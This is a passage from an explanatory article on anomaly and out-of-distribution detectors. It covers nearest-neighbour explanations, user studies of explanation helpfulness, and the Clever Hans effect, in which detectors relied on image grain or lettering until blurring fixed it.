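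average over the other C − 1 classes of ‖CF(z, y) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

where CF(z, y) is a counterfactual for class y and μ is the mean of the training features. A low value means OOD. In the simpler of two versions, the counterfactual is just the nearest training example from class y, called a nearest unlike neighbour. On CIFAR-100 this version has an average AUROC of 97.1% over four OOD sets, against 82.9% for kNN distance, and takes 8.7 ms per image on a 28-core processor.

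The explanation shows the nearest training images from the predicted class in one row and those from every other class in further rows. Stoica and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 of MNIST and treated 6 to 9 as OOD. The detector had an AUROC of 89.2% and an FPR95 of 44.3%, meaning that it accepted 44.3% of the unfamiliar digits at the threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In their main example, the network classifies an 8 as a 3, but the 8 is closer to the 2s than to the 3s and looks like neither. In another, it classifies an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the nearest examples are 5s, which the image resembles.

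In both examples, the nearest class is not the predicted one. A person can tell the examples apart by looking at the images, but someone who trusted the distances alone would conclude that the 8 was a 2. Looking works for handwritten digits, but few people could judge liver scans this way. The display also includes the nearest examples of the predicted class, which do not enter the formula and so do not explain the score. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations rest on individual cases and leave user studies to future work.

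*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested explanations of product defects on 32 people, who gave 582 responses. Each person saw a product image, a system's prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right and whether the explanation helped. An explanation counted as effective if the person found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, and as misleading if the person found it helpful but judged wrongly. The paper's own system, CONVAD, misled people least, in 3.1% of responses. The explanations of two competing systems were effective in only 18.3% and 44.2% of responses. Even these figures may be too high, because people who could see the defect themselves would have judged correctly without an explanation.

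### Correct scores for the wrong reasons

A detector can be unreliable even when its explanations are convincing. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues warn in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) that unsupervised models often reach correct results by relying on irrelevant details. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found the effect, at least in some cases, in every detector it examined.

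Their main example is a very simple detector that compares a product photograph with defect-free training photographs, pixel by pixel. Its score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest ones. On five kinds of product from MVTec AD, its F1 score averaged 0.92. (F1 is 1 only if a detector finds every defect and raises no false alarms.) Heatmaps showed that most of the detector's score came from pixels on the actual defects, as it should, but some came from the background.

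Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the score by spatial frequency, from broad patches of colour to fine grain, and traced the background part to the fine grain. To test whether this mattered, they replaced the program that shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels with one that also smooths them slightly, which most people would consider an improvement. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

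In a made-up example, grain adds 0.001 to each squared difference. A colour photograph of that size has 150,528 values, so grain adds about 150 to every score. A defect that changes 500 values by 0.5 adds another 125, which brings the score to 275, and a threshold of 200 separates it from the good products. If smoothing reduces the grain's share to 60, the same defect scores 185 and passes, because the threshold relied on grain that was unrelated to the defect.

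In this example, resetting the threshold on new photographs of good products would solve the problem, and it might also have recovered some of the real losses. But nobody would reset it without knowing that something had changed, and the tests before the change gave no warning.

The same can happen with learned features, and looking at neighbour images may not reveal it. PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, gives similar features to X-rays of different COVID-19 patients. An assessor comparing two such X-rays would probably find the match reasonable. Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity to lettering on the images. A classifier using these features wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of 25 negative X-rays from the more varied of two sources, but in none from the other.

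### Finding the fault by inspection

Defenders of simple detectors can reply that inspection is what exposed the fault. For the pixel detector, the division by frequency is exact. If the patterns vₖ are at right angles to one another, have length one and together can describe any image, then

‖x − u‖² = Σ (vₖ · (x − u))²

so each frequency's share of the distance to a training image u is simply one term of the sum. The remedy was equally simple. Kauffmann and colleagues blurred every image slightly before scoring it, which removes most of the fine grain.

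| Average F1 score | Original shrinking program | Smoother program |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pixel distance with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore, which compares encoder features of small patches, had a milder form of the same weakness, and the blur helped it too, so the encoder did not prevent a repair. But the researchers found the cause in the pixel detector, where they could follow every term, and then applied the same fix to PatchCore. They also removed text-sensitive features from CLIP, the general image encoder on which PubMedCLIP builds. After that, adding a logo to every image no longer reduced accuracy at telling trucks apart. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the institute of several of the researchers, is more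 cautious, saying that such explanations can remove hidden flaws "in some cases".

The reply holds only if somebody examines the detector with a suitable method. The ordinary heatmaps mostly marked real defects and could have reassured an assessor, whereas the frequency analysis revealed the weakness. Whether fine detail is irrelevant also depends on the product. A blur that makes the detector more reliable on bottles could hide a hairline crack in a brake disc, and an engineer would need to know about such cracks to object to the blur.
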